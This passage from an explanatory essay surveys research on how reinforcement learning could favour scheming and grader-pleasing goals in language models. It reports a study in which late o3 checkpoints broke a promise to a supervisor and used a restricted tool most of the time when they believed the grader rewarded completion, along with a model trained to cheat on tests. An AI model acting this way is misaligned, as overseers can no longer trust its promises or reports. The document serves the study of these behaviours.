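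dL/dt = κηg,

where g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward lies above that of the alternatives, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour that starts at one in a thousand has L = −6.9, and one that starts at one in a million has L = −13.8. With the same advantage, the second takes only twice as long to reach 50 per cent. A modest difference in reward can therefore outweigh an enormous difference in initial frequency.

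Scheming is a special case because a successful schemer earns the same reward as an honest model, so g is zero and, by the equation, the odds do not change. The outcome therefore depends on how often the model schemes before reinforcement learning. That frequency depends on pretraining, not on how many scheming goals a network could represent.

Training can still change how likely a trait is if the trait happens to accompany something that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial policy. A trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when it was correlated with bad ones. Its frequency could not change if none of the available actions displayed it. That last result may not carry over fully to a real network, which can generalise to behaviour it has never shown.

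### Siding with the grader

Studying one model at different stages of training can show how its dispositions change while its architecture stays the same. The full paper by Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), does this for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It uses versions saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It measures how far each version acted on its beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward.

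Good scores don't show which goal a model has, because a model whose goal is to please the grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues' agent in the maze with red doors raises a similar problem, since it could be seeking doors or red things, but a developer could distinguish those goals by adding a blue door. Adding more training environments may not distinguish a model that aims to please the grader from one that aims to do what its developers intend, since a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well in all of them.

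Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two copies used a given style. If both copies follow the grader, the difference is large and positive. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because models may disbelieve such claims or treat them as a test.

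In one experiment, the conflict was over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it then broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

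The tendency to side with the grader also grew on average across 14 coding tests, in which the conflict was over neutral choices such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

All these versions of o3 have the same architecture, so expressivity cannot explain why they behave differently. The difference must come from how training changed their weights.

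When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law, the differences changed comparatively little over the run. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that later versions are just better at applying what they learn from documents. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, sided with the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

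These results are stronger evidence of goal pursuit than success on a task is, because the late version changed its actions when its beliefs about how to please the grader changed. A fixed habit of finishing every task would have produced the same behaviour in both copies. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other aim. They treat reward-seeking as something a model may show in some kinds of task but not others. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model plans, since a learned rule to do whatever the grader prefers could have the same effect.

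The finding may not hold for all reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It differs from o3 in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't identify which feature of o3's training was responsible for the effect.

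### Many environments and one strategy

The variety of the training tasks may be one factor. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

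A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which adds 0.01 to the logarithm of the weight of any strategy that succeeds in the current environment. Reasoning about the grader works everywhere, so it gains 10 in total. A habit that works in only one of M environments gains 10/M. If grader reasoning starts out a thousand times rarer than the habit, these are its final shares in a contest between the two:

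| Number of environments | Final share of grader reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 100 | 95% |

The calculation ignores that gains shrink once success becomes common, and it assumes both strategies work equally well. *Physics of RL*, a post about a more careful toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it was at the start, and the variety required follows a simple scaling law.

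This prediction gives a reason to doubt that varied training will teach a model the intended goal. Adding levels with the coin in different places should stop an agent from merely running right. But the same variety may favour an agent that works out what the grader will reward in each level.

### Holding the network fixed and varying its training

Experiments on the o3 versions compared stages of one run, so they can't separate the effect of more varied environments from that of more training. A better test would start from many copies of one pretrained model and give each the same amount of reinforcement learning, spread over one, ten, a hundred or a thousand environments. Researchers could then measure how many steps each copy can plan without writing them out, for example on star graphs, and how strongly it favours what the grader rewards. If models with equal planning ability differed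 widely on the second measure, and those differences matched differences in their training tasks, this would show that planning ability does not determine the goal.

Researchers could test counting arguments directly with small agents. They could design a game in which several goals earn the same reward, such as reaching the coin, the right-hand wall or the brightest object, and train thousands of agents from different random seeds. They could then move the three apart to see how many agents had learned each goal. These shares would estimate how likely training is to produce each goal, which the counting argument doesn't establish. If the shares stayed the same when researchers added more decoy objects that also earned the reward, the number of available goals would have little influence on which one an agent learns.

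For language models, the harder problem is finding out why a model seeks the grader's approval. Researchers could use invented documents to convince one copy of a model that its scores will affect later training, and another that the grader still scores its answers but nobody will ever use the scores. A model that values approval for its own sake should try to please the grader in both cases, whereas one that is protecting some other goal should stop trying in the second. Researchers could also check this by changing the model's activations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has found that steering its model Claude Fable 5 against an internal representation of the grader changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. Repeating that intervention in the two copies would show whether the same representation drives behaviour in both.
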